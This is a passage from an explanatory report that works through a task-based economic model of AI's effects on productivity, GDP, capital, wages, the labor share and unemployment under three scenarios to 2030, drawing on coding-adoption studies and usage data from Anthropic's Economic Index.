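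The most detailed evidence on finished output comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of all three generations at successive stages of production.

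| Measure of output | Multiplied by | In logs |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 2.85 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | 1.03 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 | 0.26 |

The same tools therefore produce a gain larger than the extreme scenario's 0.80 or smaller than the modest scenario's 0.30, depending on where one measures it. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the people who still review the code and decide what to ship. On four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch. Their study is not an experiment, it leaves out software that companies write for internal use, and a count of releases misses any improvement in what each release contains. But these problems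 cannot explain a gap as wide as that between a factor of 17 at one end and 1.3 at the other.

The right row for the model depends on what counts as a task. If the task is writing code, a gain above 1 is reasonable, but the hours spent on review and release don't count as work done with AI, so AI's share of task instances is smaller. If the task is producing software, AI's share is larger and the gain is about 0.26. A forecaster who combines the first definition's large gain with the second's large share will predict far too much growth. Generative AI has also advanced furthest in software, so the average gain over all cognitive work is probably lower than either figure suggests. A fair starting range is therefore 0.30 to 0.45, and 0.80 would require AI to take over much of the checking too.

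### From cheaper tasks to a more productive economy

Acemoglu used a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy from its effect on single tasks, and so did Tamkin and McCrory. Under the theorem, when an activity becomes cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the activity's share of all spending times the cost saving. Suppose contract reviews make up 1 percent of spending and their cost falls by 10 percent. The economy can then produce as much as before with 0.1 percent fewer resources. The theorem assumes that prices reflect costs and that labor and capital are already used where they are worth most. It is exact only for very small changes.

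Before AI, workers performed all the tasks that AI affects in the model, and their pay makes up 60 percent of the economy's income. Tasks that account for a fraction m of pay therefore account for 0.6 × m of spending. People use AI on a fraction d of the instances, and each of these becomes cheaper by a. Multiplying the pieces gives the gain in measured TFP:

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

With the values for the start of 2030, the three results are:

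- Modest: 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0072, or 0.7 percent
- Substantial: 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.0324, or 3.2 percent
- Extreme: 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.144, or 14.4 percent

The extreme result is 20 times the modest one, mostly because AI's share of task instances, m × d, is 7.5 times as large. The gain per instance is 2.7 times as large.

The full model gives TFP gains of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent in the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. In the extreme scenario, the formula overshoots the model by about 2.5 percentage points once the two are made comparable. The formula's 14.4 log points equal 15.5 percent, and the model gives 13.0 percent without the roughly 0.4 points from additional research, which the formula leaves out.

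It overshoots because it holds the share of spending fixed while costs fall. In the extreme scenario, the instances that AI performs account for 0.6 × 0.30 = 18 percent of spending at the old prices. When they become cheaper, people buy more of them, but not enough to keep spending on them constant, because tasks complement each other. A company that can get contracts reviewed at half the price still needs someone to negotiate them, so it will not order twice as many reviews. The model represents this with an elasticity across tasks, σ, of 0.5.

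As costs fall by the full 0.80, the share of spending shrinks from 18 to about 13 percent, so later savings apply to a smaller part of the economy than earlier ones. The share averages 15.3 percent over the whole fall, and 0.153 × 0.80 = 0.122, which converts to the model's 13.0 percent. In the modest scenario, costs fall so little that the share hardly changes, and the formula is almost exact.

If tasks depend on each other more than the model assumes, the gain is smaller. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows it. Using 0.25 for the whole economy would lower the extreme scenario's gain only slightly, from 13.0 percent to 12.0 percent, even though it is a large change from the model's assumption.

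The same mechanism limits the productivity gain from better AI if people don't also use it more widely. However good AI becomes, it cannot produce the extreme scenario's gain while people use it for only 4 percent of their work. If AI performed its task instances at no cost, the model's equation would give a TFP gain of 5 percent with the modest scenario's share of instances, 16 percent with the substantial scenario's and 49 percent with the extreme scenario's.

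A task instance that becomes 36 percent cheaper (a = 0.45) adds the same amount to productivity whether AI replaces the worker or helps the worker finish sooner, because the formula does not include the share of instances that AI automates. That share does affect how much capital the economy needs, how much GDP rises and who receives the income.

That result depends on the model applying the same gain to both kinds of use. The workplace studies mostly measure people who work with AI or review its output. When AI does a task alone, the saving depends on the price of computing and on how often errors go unnoticed, which those studies do not measure. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90 percent of its instances without a worker, so the value of 0.80 has the weakest support of the three.

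## How automation, new tasks and capital determine GDP and who receives the gains

When AI reviews a contract without a lawyer, the economy needs more computers, the lawyer is free for other work, and the money for the review goes to whoever owns the computers. The effects on GDP and pay therefore depend on how much work AI does without a person, how many new tasks people get, and how easily the economy can add capital.

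### Automation, augmentation and new tasks

In the online explorer, Anthropic explains the terms with a nurse's job. AI can help her draft discharge instructions and plan the shift's care schedule, which is augmentation. It may chart patients' vital signs or order the ward's supplies without her, which is automation. AI can't bathe a patient. The nurse may also get new tasks, such as checking how well an AI triages patients or reviewing a care plan proposed by AI. Economists call this reinstatement, because it gives work back to people.

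Suppose a contract review costs $100 in lawyers' time and AI lowers the cost to $64. The saving is $36 whether the $64 pays for less of the lawyers' time (augmentation) or for computers and software (automation).

The automation share, ψ, is 0.50, 0.75 or 0.90 of the instances that AI performs in the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. The reinstatement ratio, ρ, is 0.50, 0.25 or 0 new tasks per task automated. Together with AI's share of all task instances, m × d, they give the net loss of human work:

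net loss = (1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d

This comes to 1 percent of all task instances in the modest scenario, 6.75 percent in the substantial and 27 percent in the extreme.

### How much AI does without a person

The values of ψ are based on the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) used Claude to sort conversations into five patterns, grouped as automation or augmentation. Automation covers directive use, where a person hands over a whole task, and feedback loops, where the person also returns corrections. Augmentation covers asking for explanations, working with Claude on something over several rounds, and asking for comments on one's own work.

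In August 2025, 49 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat product, counted as automation, compared with 77 percent on the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. These shares are close to the values for the modest and substantial scenarios. Korinek and colleagues describe a value of 0.9 as a world in which AI agents do most of the work.

The chat figure depends heavily on how chats are classified. When Appel and colleagues repeated the sorting with an older version of Claude, they got 45 percent. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) uses data from the same index but counts feedback loops as augmentation, which puts automation at 21.3 percent. Counting feedback loops (32.5 percent) as automation instead would raise it to 53.8 percent.

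Chat did not move toward 0.9 in later editions of the index. Augmentation rose to 52 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 53 percent in February 2026, according to PPC Land, so automation fell slightly below half. Anthropic (2026) found in the March edition that automation had also fallen sharply on the API. That decline may be partly technical, because Claude Code, a coding tool that splits one job into many small requests, had grown to a large share of API traffic.

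A move from chat to agents could still raise ψ quickly. The June edition of Anthropic (2026), the latest listed on Anthropic's index page in mid-November, compares how people produce blog posts and articles with different products. The median conversation in chat and Cowork, an agent for office work, takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with a single human prompt in the median Claude Code session. Across all kinds of output, about two thirds of the difference in autonomy between the products comes from people delegating more of the same task. Average autonomy can therefore rise simply because people switch products.

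But a conversation that looks automated may still be part of a person's work. If a lawyer asks Claude to draft a clause and then checks it, the index counts the conversation as directive, but in the model a task instance is automated only if no worker performs it. The index also counts conversations, while the model weights tasks by pay. Anthropic found that people took 1.53 times as many turns in conversations about the best-paid third of work as in those about the worst-paid third, which suggests that they stay more involved when the work pays more. Both problems make the index overstate ψ, so 0.50 is probably high for chat today, and 0.90 would require a large change in how people work.

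### How many new tasks people get

The reinstatement ratio is the rate at which new tasks appear divided by the rate at which automation takes tasks from workers. The scenarios base it on a 2019 study in which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated both rates for the United States. New tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but appeared at about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario keeps the recent ratio of 0.50, the substantial scenario halves it, and the extreme scenario assumes AI creates no new tasks for people.

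Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these historical ratios from changes in labor's share of income within industries, not from counts of tasks. They treated a fall in that share as automation and a rise as new work, so anything else that changed it could distort the ratios.

New tasks are already appearing at companies that use a lot of AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce, so people have begun to build tools that make the agents' work visible and to monitor chains of agents, which the paper calls "meta-work". Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but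 less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles around it.

The ratio of new tasks to automated ones is therefore not exactly zero now, at least at an AI company, but neither study measures it. Some of the supervision may already be counted as augmentation, since the gain per instance is supposed to account for the time people spend checking AI's output. Counting that time as a new task too would count it twice. Agents may also take over the monitoring, which would make the extreme scenario's ratio of zero more plausible by 2030.

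### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In the substantial scenario, measured TFP ends 3.1 percent above the no-AI path and GDP ends 8.3 percent above it. Additional capital accounts for most of the gap between the two figures.

Suppose AI takes over the reviewing that a thousand lawyers used to do. The reviews now require computers, data centers and electricity. Once the lawyers find other jobs, they produce something else, and the people and machines they work with produce more too. The economy has as many workers as before, but firms need more capital. Their competition for it raises its rental price. The higher return leads people at home or abroad to save and invest more, and the capital stock grows.

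With the number of workers fixed, the log gain in GDP is the TFP gain plus the capital share times the log gain in capital. In the substantial scenario, this is roughly 0.032 + 0.4 × 0.135 = 0.086. Capital contributes 0.054, more than three fifths of the gain.

The size of these adjustments also depends on two other numbers, which are the same in every scenario. The elasticity across tasks, σ, measures how easily the economy substitutes one task for another. At the paper's value of 0.5, a 10 percent rise in the relative price of a task lowers the relative quantity people buy by about 5 percent, so they spend more on it. Korinek and colleagues take this value from a 2022 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who relied on Anders Humlum's estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below one to above one, and a 2026 paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti assumes a value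 below 0.5.

The capital supply elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which the capital stock rises when its rental price rises 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3, half the value they start from. That value comes from a 2022 study of household wealth by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo, whose central estimate converts to about 6. Korinek and colleagues halve it because the study describes adjustments that take decades, and because the three economists already called their estimate conservative, as much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that 3 is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They justify it on the grounds that automated cognitive work mostly needs computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and builders can finish in a year or two.

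### The substantial scenario worked through

The paper's Equation 11 approximates the results with four formulas, which leave out unemployment and the effect of additional research. In these formulas, Δ ln is the log gap from the no-AI path, r is the rental price of capital, w is the average wage, s is the labor share and Y/L is output per worker.

The first formula gives the price of capital:

Δ ln r ≈ [m d a + ((1 − ρ) − (1 − σ) a) × ψ m d / 0.4] / (ε + σ/0.6)

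The expression in square brackets is the additional capital that AI would require if its price did not change. In the substantial scenario, AI performs m × d = 0.12 of task instances at a gain of a = 0.45, so m d a is 0.054. It automates ψ m d = 0.09 of all instances. The result is

Δ ln r ≈ [0.054 + (0.75 − 0.225) × 0.09/0.4] / (3 + 0.833) = 0.172/3.833 = 0.045

Without AI, the rental price is 11.5 percent of the capital's value per year, of which 5 points cover depreciation, so owners earn a net return of 6.5 percent. If the rental price rises by 0.045 in logs, the net return rises to 7.0 percent.

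The second formula gives the average wage:

Δ ln w ≈ m d a − (0.4/0.6) × Δ ln r = 0.054 − 0.030 = 0.024

More than half of the productivity gain goes to paying the higher price of capital. If that price did not rise, workers would receive the entire gain and their pay would rise by 0.054.

The labor share changes through three channels:

Δ ln s ≈ −(1 − ρ) ψ m d + (1 − σ) ψ m d a − (1 − σ) × (0.4/0.6) × Δ ln r

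- Automation moves all the pay for a task to capital, even if the saving is tiny, and new tasks bring some of it back. The net effect is −0.0675.
- Automated work takes a smaller share of spending as it becomes cheaper, because tasks complement each other. A larger share therefore goes to the work that people still do, which adds 0.020.
- The price of capital rises, and because tasks need each other, spending on capital's tasks rises with it. This takes away another 0.015.

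The sum is −0.062, which lowers the labor share from 60 to 56.4 percent. Output per worker then follows from the wage and the labor share:

Δ ln (Y/L) = Δ ln w − Δ ln s ≈ 0.024 + 0.062 = 0.086

In ordinary percentages, GDP is 9.0 percent above the no-AI path. The exact equations give 8.9 percent and a labor share of 56.1 percent. Unemployment explains most of the gap between 8.9 percent and the headline figure of 8.3 percent.

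The uncertainty about σ hardly changes the results here. Under the same formulas, GDP is 8.8 percent above the no-AI path with σ at 0.25 and 9.4 percent above it with σ at 1. The labor share stays between 56 and 57 percent.

### Which inputs separate the scenarios

The paper changes all its scenario inputs at once, so its results do not show which ones matter most. The inputs can be changed separately using its Proposition 1, the exact solution for an economy with full employment. The figures below are calculated from that proposition and do not appear in the paper. The calculation starts from the substantial scenario, sets some inputs to their 2030 values in the extreme scenario, and leaves out unemployment and additional research.

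| Inputs set to their extreme values | GDP, % above no-AI path | Average wage, % above no-AI path | Labor share, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (substantial scenario) | 8.9 | 1.7 | 56.1 |
| Affected share (m) | 15.5 | 2.7 | 53.4 |
| Diffusion share (d) | 13.8 | 2.5 | 54.0 |
| Gain per instance (a) | 11.1 | 5.1 | 56.7 |
| Automation share and reinstatement ratio (ψ, ρ) | 12.2 | −0.4 | 53.3 |
| m and d | 24.8 | 3.7 | 49.9 |
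| a, ψ and ρ | 14.4 | 3.2 | 54.1 |
| All five | 43.3 | 6.5 | 44.6 |

AI's share of the work affects GDP most. Raising m and d together takes GDP from 8.9 to 24.8 percent above the no-AI path, while making AI much more productive and much more autonomous on the same work takes it only to 14.4 percent. A better or more autonomous AI also adds more when people use it for more of their work, so the inputs reinforce each other. Making all four changes together puts GDP 43 percent above the no-AI path, while their separate effects add up to only 26 percent.

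Multiplying the inputs also turns moderate disagreements about them into large disagreements about GDP. Two economists who differ by a factor of less than two on each of m, d and a can estimate GDP gains that differ by a factor of four or five.

Two kinds of AI progress with similar effects on GDP can have opposite effects on pay. A larger gain per instance raises the average wage to 5.1 percent above the no-AI path and slightly raises the labor share. More automation with no new tasks raises GDP more but leaves the average wage slightly below the no-AI path.

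Lowering ρ, the ratio of new tasks, from 0.25 to 0 raises GDP from 8.9 to 10.9 percent above the no-AI path, so the economy in the model is richer when AI creates no new tasks for people. This is because each new task replaces an old one that capital performed, which reduces the need for capital without lowering costs. Korinek and colleagues state that new tasks add no variety to what the economy produces. Real new work usually exists because someone wants the result, as with the nurse who catches an AI's triage errors, so the model probably understates GDP in a future with many new tasks.

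### When capital is hard to add

The paper tests its assumption about capital by running the full model, including unemployment, with other values of ε, the elasticity of capital supply. If ε is infinite, investors supply any amount of capital at the old return.

| Scenario and ε | GDP, % above no-AI path | Average wage, % above no-AI path | Capital stock, % above no-AI path | Net return, % a year | Labor share, % |
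|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, 1 | 6.4 | −1.6 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 55.1 |
| Substantial, 3 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 56.1 |
| Substantial, 6 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 56.5 |
| Substantial, infinite | 10.0 | 5.6 | 18.2 | 6.5 | 57.0 |
| Extreme, 1 | 21.3 | −9.2 | 33.5 | 10.3 | 41.2 |
| Extreme, 3 | 32.4 | 9.7 | 56.3 | 8.3 | 45.2 |
| Extreme, 6 | 37.2 | 18.3 | 67.1 | 7.5 | 46.9 |
| Extreme, infinite | 43.3 | 30.1 | 82.2 | 6.5 | 49.1 |

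GDP stays well above the no-AI path in every row, but the average wage is above that path in some rows and below it in others. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends 30 percent above the no-AI path if capital is unlimited and 9 percent below it if capital is scarce. Standard growth models treat capital as unlimited in the long run because people can always build more machines. In that case, technical progress cannot lower the average wage, although the labor share still falls. The wage losses from scarce capital are therefore temporary in theory, but they could last well beyond 2030.

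The average wage falls when automation takes a lot of pay from workers, saves little, and finds little additional capital. The paper's footnote 3 approximates the elasticity below which this happens:

ε* ≈ [0.4 − σ + ψ × ((1 − ρ)/a − (1 − σ))] / 0.6

The formula gives 0.8 for the modest scenario, 1.3 for the substantial and 1.0 for the extreme, all far below the assumed value of 3. But the formula is accurate only for small changes, and solving Proposition 1 exactly gives 0.9, 1.7 and 2.1. For wages to fall in the extreme scenario, the elasticity would therefore have to be about a third lower than the paper assumes, rather than two thirds lower as the formula implies.

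### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it replaces workers but does their work only slightly better. Self-checkout is a common example, since it takes work away from cashiers but leaves much of it to customers. Korinek and colleagues construct such a case in footnote 14. They keep AI's capability, use and gain per instance at the substantial scenario's values, use the extreme scenario's values for automation, new tasks and the difficulty of finding a new job, and lower ε to 1.

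GDP then ends 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario's 8.3 percent. But total labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP, so capital income rises by about 11.5 percent of no-AI GDP. Restoring the income of cognitive occupations to its no-AI level would take 84 percent of the GDP gain, so a government that looked only at GDP would greatly overestimate how much it had to share.

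This result does not require scarce capital. If the substantial scenario had the modest scenario's gain per instance of 0.30, Proposition 1 implies that GDP would be 7.8 percent above the no-AI path and the average wage would be almost unchanged. With a gain of only 0.10, GDP would still be 6.2 percent higher, but the average wage would be 2.2 percent lower, even with ε at 3. Most of the GDP gain in the substantial scenario comes from moving work to capital, and it remains even if AI is barely better than the people it replaces. The gain per instance therefore matters more for workers than its small effect on GDP suggests.

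### Objections to how the model treats capital

The model has a single kind of capital, so a data center, a truck and an apartment building are interchangeable. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this and call the structure deliberately simple. They also leave out improvements in machines at tasks automated before 2024, which could raise growth and help sustain the labor share. They mention these as possible extensions.

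The paper's defense of ε = 3 depends on a distinction that the model omits, between AI chips and other capital. Investors around the world may well finance chips and install them in a year or two, but a larger economy also needs more of other kinds of capital. With all inputs at their extreme values, Proposition 1 implies a capital stock 67 percent above the no-AI path. Almost half of that increase, about 31 percentage points, is capital for work that AI does not perform, including buildings, vehicles and factory machines, which take longer to add.

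The investment required is also very large. The model's capital stock is about 3.5 times GDP, or $117 trillion on the no-AI path at the start of 2030. In the substantial scenario it is 13.8 percent larger, which requires about $16 trillion of additional capital in three and a half years. That is roughly 14 percent of GDP a year, on top of the 7 percent that already goes to expanding the capital stock on the no-AI path. The extreme scenario requires about $66 trillion of additional capital, or about half of GDP every year. Even with ε at 1, it would take about a third. Foreign investors could supply some of this capital, but then part of the income would go abroad and Americans would gain less than the increase in GDP.

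A fixed elasticity also leaves out how people decide to save. Someone who expects to be much richer in three years has little reason to save now unless the return is high. Faster growth raises the return that savers require, but ε stays at 3 in every scenario. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge in footnote 13 that including this connection could raise the return to capital substantially, and they plan to add it to a future version. Their test with ε at 1 suggests that the change would reduce growth and wages and give the owners of capital a larger share of income. The correction would be largest in the extreme scenario, where growth is fastest, so its GDP gain of 32.4 percent and its higher average wage look too optimistic.

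Depreciation reduces the gains further, because GDP counts spending on replacing worn-out capital as output. At the model's depreciation rate of 5 percent a year, replacing the additional capital takes 2.4 of the 8.3 points that AI adds to GDP in the substantial scenario and nearly 10 of the 32.4 points in the extreme one. Computer chips lose value much faster than buildings, so an economy that adds mainly chips would have to spend more of its new output on replacing them.

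## What happens to displaced workers: new jobs, wages and unemployment

The GDP calculations so far mostly assume that people whose tasks AI takes over soon work elsewhere, but in the full model they first have to find a job. At the start of 2030, the unemployment rate among cognitive workers is still at its normal 2.9 percent in the modest scenario, but it is 4.5 percent in the substantial scenario and 17.9 percent in the extreme one.

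In the extreme scenario, for example, AI takes over much of the programming at a software engineer's company, which then wants fewer engineers at the current salary. Salaries fall, but too slowly to prevent her layoff. She applies for other cognitive jobs, which are getting scarcer, and for jobs that AI does not affect, such as electrician, but she lacks the training for those.

### Why the other occupations gain workers

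In the model, AI does not make electricians or cooks any more productive. But a larger economy needs more wiring and more meals, so demand for their work rises in step with output. It falls a little when their wage rises, because customers buy less of what becomes more expensive. Equation 13 in the paper by Korinek and colleagues combines the two effects:

Δ ln ℓ_N = Δ ln (Y/L) − σ × Δ ln w

ℓ_N is the number of people the other occupations would employ if workers could move freely, Y/L is output per worker, w is the average wage and σ is the elasticity across tasks, 0.5. With free movement in the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.9 percent above the no-AI path and the average wage is 1.7 percent above it. In logs, the formula gives 0.085 − 0.5 × 0.017 = 0.077, so the other occupations would employ about 8 percent more people.

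AI does not change the size of the labor force, so these workers must come from the cognitive occupations. That group is much larger, so its percentage loss is smaller, at 8 × 0.376/0.624 = 4.8 percent. The same calculation for the extreme scenario gives 39 percent more workers in the other occupations and 23 percent fewer in cognitive ones, with GDP 43 percent above the no-AI path. As long as AI raises the average wage, the percentage loss of cognitive jobs is therefore smaller than the percentage gain in GDP.

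These numbers are targets that employment moves toward. Between mid-2026 and 2030, cognitive employment falls by 0.5, 3.9 and 21.5 percent in the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, so the cuts nearly keep pace with the targets, but hiring in other occupations lags behind. In the extreme scenario, the paper's figures for output and wages imply that other occupations employ only about 14 percent more people than they would without AI, far short of the 39 percent target. They add fewer than four jobs for every ten cognitive jobs that disappear.

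Displaced workers fare much better in the substantial scenario. Anthropic's online explorer shows 2.5 percent of all workers displaced from knowledge work by 2030. This includes 1.8 percent of all workers who have moved to other occupations and 0.7 percent who still need to.

### From a lower wage to a layoff

If pay for cognitive work fell far enough, firms would keep everyone. In the model, however, pay falls only gradually toward this market-clearing level. Wage rigidity, ξ, is the share of the gap between actual and market-clearing pay that remains after a year. At the paper's value of 0.5, half the gap remains after one year and a quarter after two.

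While pay is above the market-clearing level, firms want fewer cognitive workers than are available. They first stop replacing people who leave, then lay people off if they still have too many. In a normal month, 0.63 percent of cognitive workers leave, or about 6 at a company that employs 1,000 of them. In the last year of the extreme scenario, the number firms want falls by roughly 1.2 percent a month, or 12 jobs at that company, so it must lay off at least 6 people that month. It probably lays off more, because fewer people quit when other jobs are hard to find.

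In the substantial scenario, companies' target headcount falls by less than 0.2 percent a month even in the last year, so they can shrink without AI-related layoffs. This mainly hurts people already looking for work, who find fewer openings. Interviewees at companies using Claude similarly described less hiring and few layoffs.

Economists don't agree on a value for ξ. Employers usually reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it in dollar terms, which suggests a value near 0.9 for people who keep their jobs. But the pay of new hires moves almost one for one with productivity, which suggests a much lower value. Korinek and colleagues choose 0.5 because they expect resistance to pay cuts to weaken when a shock is large, visible and permanent. They point out that pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, and that inflation lowered real wages by several percent in 2021–23.

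### Searching outside the old occupation

The engineer looks for work in both groups, but her search is less effective outside her old group. The search discount, μ, is the effectiveness of that search relative to an experienced applicant's. At μ = 0.17, a displaced engineer looking for a job outside cognitive work is about one-sixth as likely to be hired as an experienced applicant.

The value of 0.17 comes from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. In 2010–19, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job moved to other occupations, and 11 percent of those from other occupations moved to cognitive work. The odds of changing groups were therefore 19/81 = 0.23 for cognitive workers and 11/89 = 0.12 for the others.

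These odds depend on μ and on which group is hiring faster. If the other occupations hire at R times the rate of cognitive ones, a cognitive worker's odds of crossing are μ × R, and the odds in the opposite direction are μ / R. Multiplying the two eliminates R:

μ² = 0.23 × 0.12, so μ = 0.17

The modest scenario uses this value. Korinek and colleagues lower it to 0.08 in the substantial scenario and 0.04 in the extreme one for two reasons. First, managers and professionals leave cognitive work less easily than the average suggests. Only 10 percent of those who find a job after unemployment find one outside cognitive work, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers, and a discount based on managers and professionals alone would be about 0.09. Second, moving out of cognitive work should be harder when very many people try to do it at once and employers have not yet created the jobs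 they would move into.

The first reason depends on whom AI displaces. The same arithmetic for sales and office workers gives a discount of roughly 0.3, well above the modest scenario's value. Data entry and customer service are among the jobs where people already use AI most, and if AI displaces mainly clerks, 0.08 is too pessimistic. The second reason is the only basis for the value of 0.04, and no estimate of it exists because AI has not yet displaced a large share of workers.

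The posting speed, θ, is purely an assumption. If the growing occupations are short of 100,000 workers, each month they advertise enough jobs to replace the people who leave and to fill 10,000 of the missing places in the modest scenario, 25,000 in the substantial and 50,000 in the extreme. A value below one reflects limits on how many people employers can recruit and train at a time.

Advertising more jobs does little for the engineer when μ is very low. In the model, monthly hires can never exceed 76 percent of the effective number of searchers, and in the extreme scenario she counts as only 0.04 of a searcher outside cognitive work. Her chance of getting a job there is therefore at most 0.04 × 0.76 = 3 percent a month. Even at that rate, it would take almost two years for half of the people in her position to find work outside cognitive jobs. The extreme scenario's high unemployment therefore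 depends heavily on μ, the input with the weakest evidence.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

Korinek and colleagues test the effect of ξ by running the substantial and extreme scenarios with other values. At ξ = 0, pay adjusts fully every month.

| Scenario and ξ | GDP, % above no-AI path | Cognitive wage, % from no-AI path | Other occupations' wage, % from no-AI path | Cognitive employment, % since mid-2026 | Cognitive unemployment, % |
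|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, 0.5 | 8.3 | −0.3 | 5.9 | −3.9 | 4.5 |
| Substantial, 0.75 | 7.9 | 0.7 | 4.5 | −4.6 | 5.1 |
| Substantial, 0.9 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 3.7 | −5.0 | 5.4 |
| Extreme, 0 | 36.6 | −42.2 | 70.1 | −1.3 | 2.6 |
| Extreme, 0.5 | 32.4 | −11.5 | 33.6 | −21.5 | 17.9 |
| Extreme, 0.75 | 30.5 | −2.9 | 25.8 | −25.9 | 21.7 |
| Extreme, 0.9 | 29.2 | 2.8 | 21.1 | −28.5 | 24.0 |

In the extreme scenario, either cognitive workers take a very large pay cut or many of them lose their jobs. With fully flexible pay, their unemployment is slightly below normal, but their wage is 42.2 percent lower than it would be without AI. With very rigid pay, their wage is 2.8 percent higher than it would be without AI, but 24 percent of them are unemployed. If cognitive pay holds up in 2029, economists would therefore still need employment data to tell whether AI has done little harm.

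Pay has to fall so far because firms respond weakly to it. With σ at 0.5, a 10 percent pay cut raises the number of cognitive workers they want by only about 5 percent. Even after a 42 percent cut, the average automated task is still slightly cheaper to do with AI, because the pay cut and the higher price of capital together offset only about 0.7 of AI's 0.80 log cost advantage. On tasks where AI's advantage is smaller than average, firms would probably give the work back to people. The model doesn't allow for this, so it may exaggerate how far flexible pay would fall.

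Flexible pay also doesn't move enough people into the jobs where they are most useful. In the extreme scenario, GDP would be about 43 percent above the no-AI path if workers could move freely between occupations. If pay is flexible but changing jobs is difficult, hardly anyone is unemployed, but GDP is only 36.6 percent above that path. Too many people stay in cognitive jobs while the other occupations, where the wage is almost three times as high, can't find enough workers. This misallocation lowers GDP by 6 or 7 points. Slow pay adjustment and the unemployment it causes lower it by another 4 points, to the headline figure of 32.4 percent. In the substantial scenario, misallocation and unemployment together lower GDP by less than one point.

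The average wage is a poor guide to how workers fare overall, because it includes only those who still have a job. In the extreme scenario, raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the average wage from 9.7 to 11.9 percent above the no-AI path, even though GDP falls and more people are out of work.

### Whether the exposed occupations will shrink

Some reviewers doubt that exposed occupations will shrink, and their doubt is plausible. For example, if AI makes software much cheaper, customers may want so much more of it that companies need more engineers, even though each program takes less of an engineer's time.

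In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that when AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" (Fortune, 2026). A month later he argued that significant, lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology. Both outcomes are possible, depending on how much sales grow as prices fall. For example, if each program needs a tenth of the engineering time, a software company keeps all its engineers only if it sells ten times as many programs. If the price also falls to a tenth, that requires a demand elasticity of 1, meaning that customers keep spending the same total amount. If the price only halves, because computing, sales and support still cost money, it requires an elasticity above 3.

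The model cannot produce this kind of growth because it has no products, such as a computer program, that combine work by AI and engineers. Instead, every task instance contributes directly to GDP. When AI makes code cheaper to write, demand for the engineers' remaining work therefore rises no more than demand for plumbing does. Raising σ would not fix this. By the paper's first-order formula for employment, cognitive employment would grow only if σ exceeded 2.7 in the modest scenario and 6 in the substantial one. Some published estimates of σ are below 1 and others are above it.

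Historical evidence partly supports the reviewers. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to separate technologies that save labor from those that make workers more productive. The technologies that make workers more productive raised employment and total pay in the affected occupations. But they also predicted slower earnings growth for people already in those occupations, mainly those who were older or highly paid. An occupation can therefore grow while its experienced workers' earnings grow more slowly, which employment figures would not show.

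*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) presents a rival model of AI that comes closer to what Korinek and colleagues assume about where the jobs will go. It assigns workers five kinds of skill and uses the careers of Americans in a long-running survey to estimate how well those skills carry over between occupations. In its model, administrative occupations shrink sharply, while construction and manufacturing become more important.

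The two papers have very different wage results, though. In the paper by Korinek and colleagues, pay rises most in the occupations that need more workers. Althoff and Reichardt find that relative pay often falls most in the occupations with the largest employment gains, because AI makes the work easier and lets more people compete for it. This process, which they call simplification, also narrows inequality. With moderate AI progress, average wages rise 28 percent, and the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to those at the 10th falls 24 percent. When they include the cost of learning to use AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, the average gain drops to 0.3 percent, but inequality still falls.

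The dispute is partly about how completely AI will take over jobs. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes optimists who expect the gains from AI to raise demand for human-centered work, and pessimists who expect AI to do some jobs from start to finish. Korinek and colleagues are closer to the pessimists in their substantial and extreme scenarios, where AI usually does its tasks without a worker.

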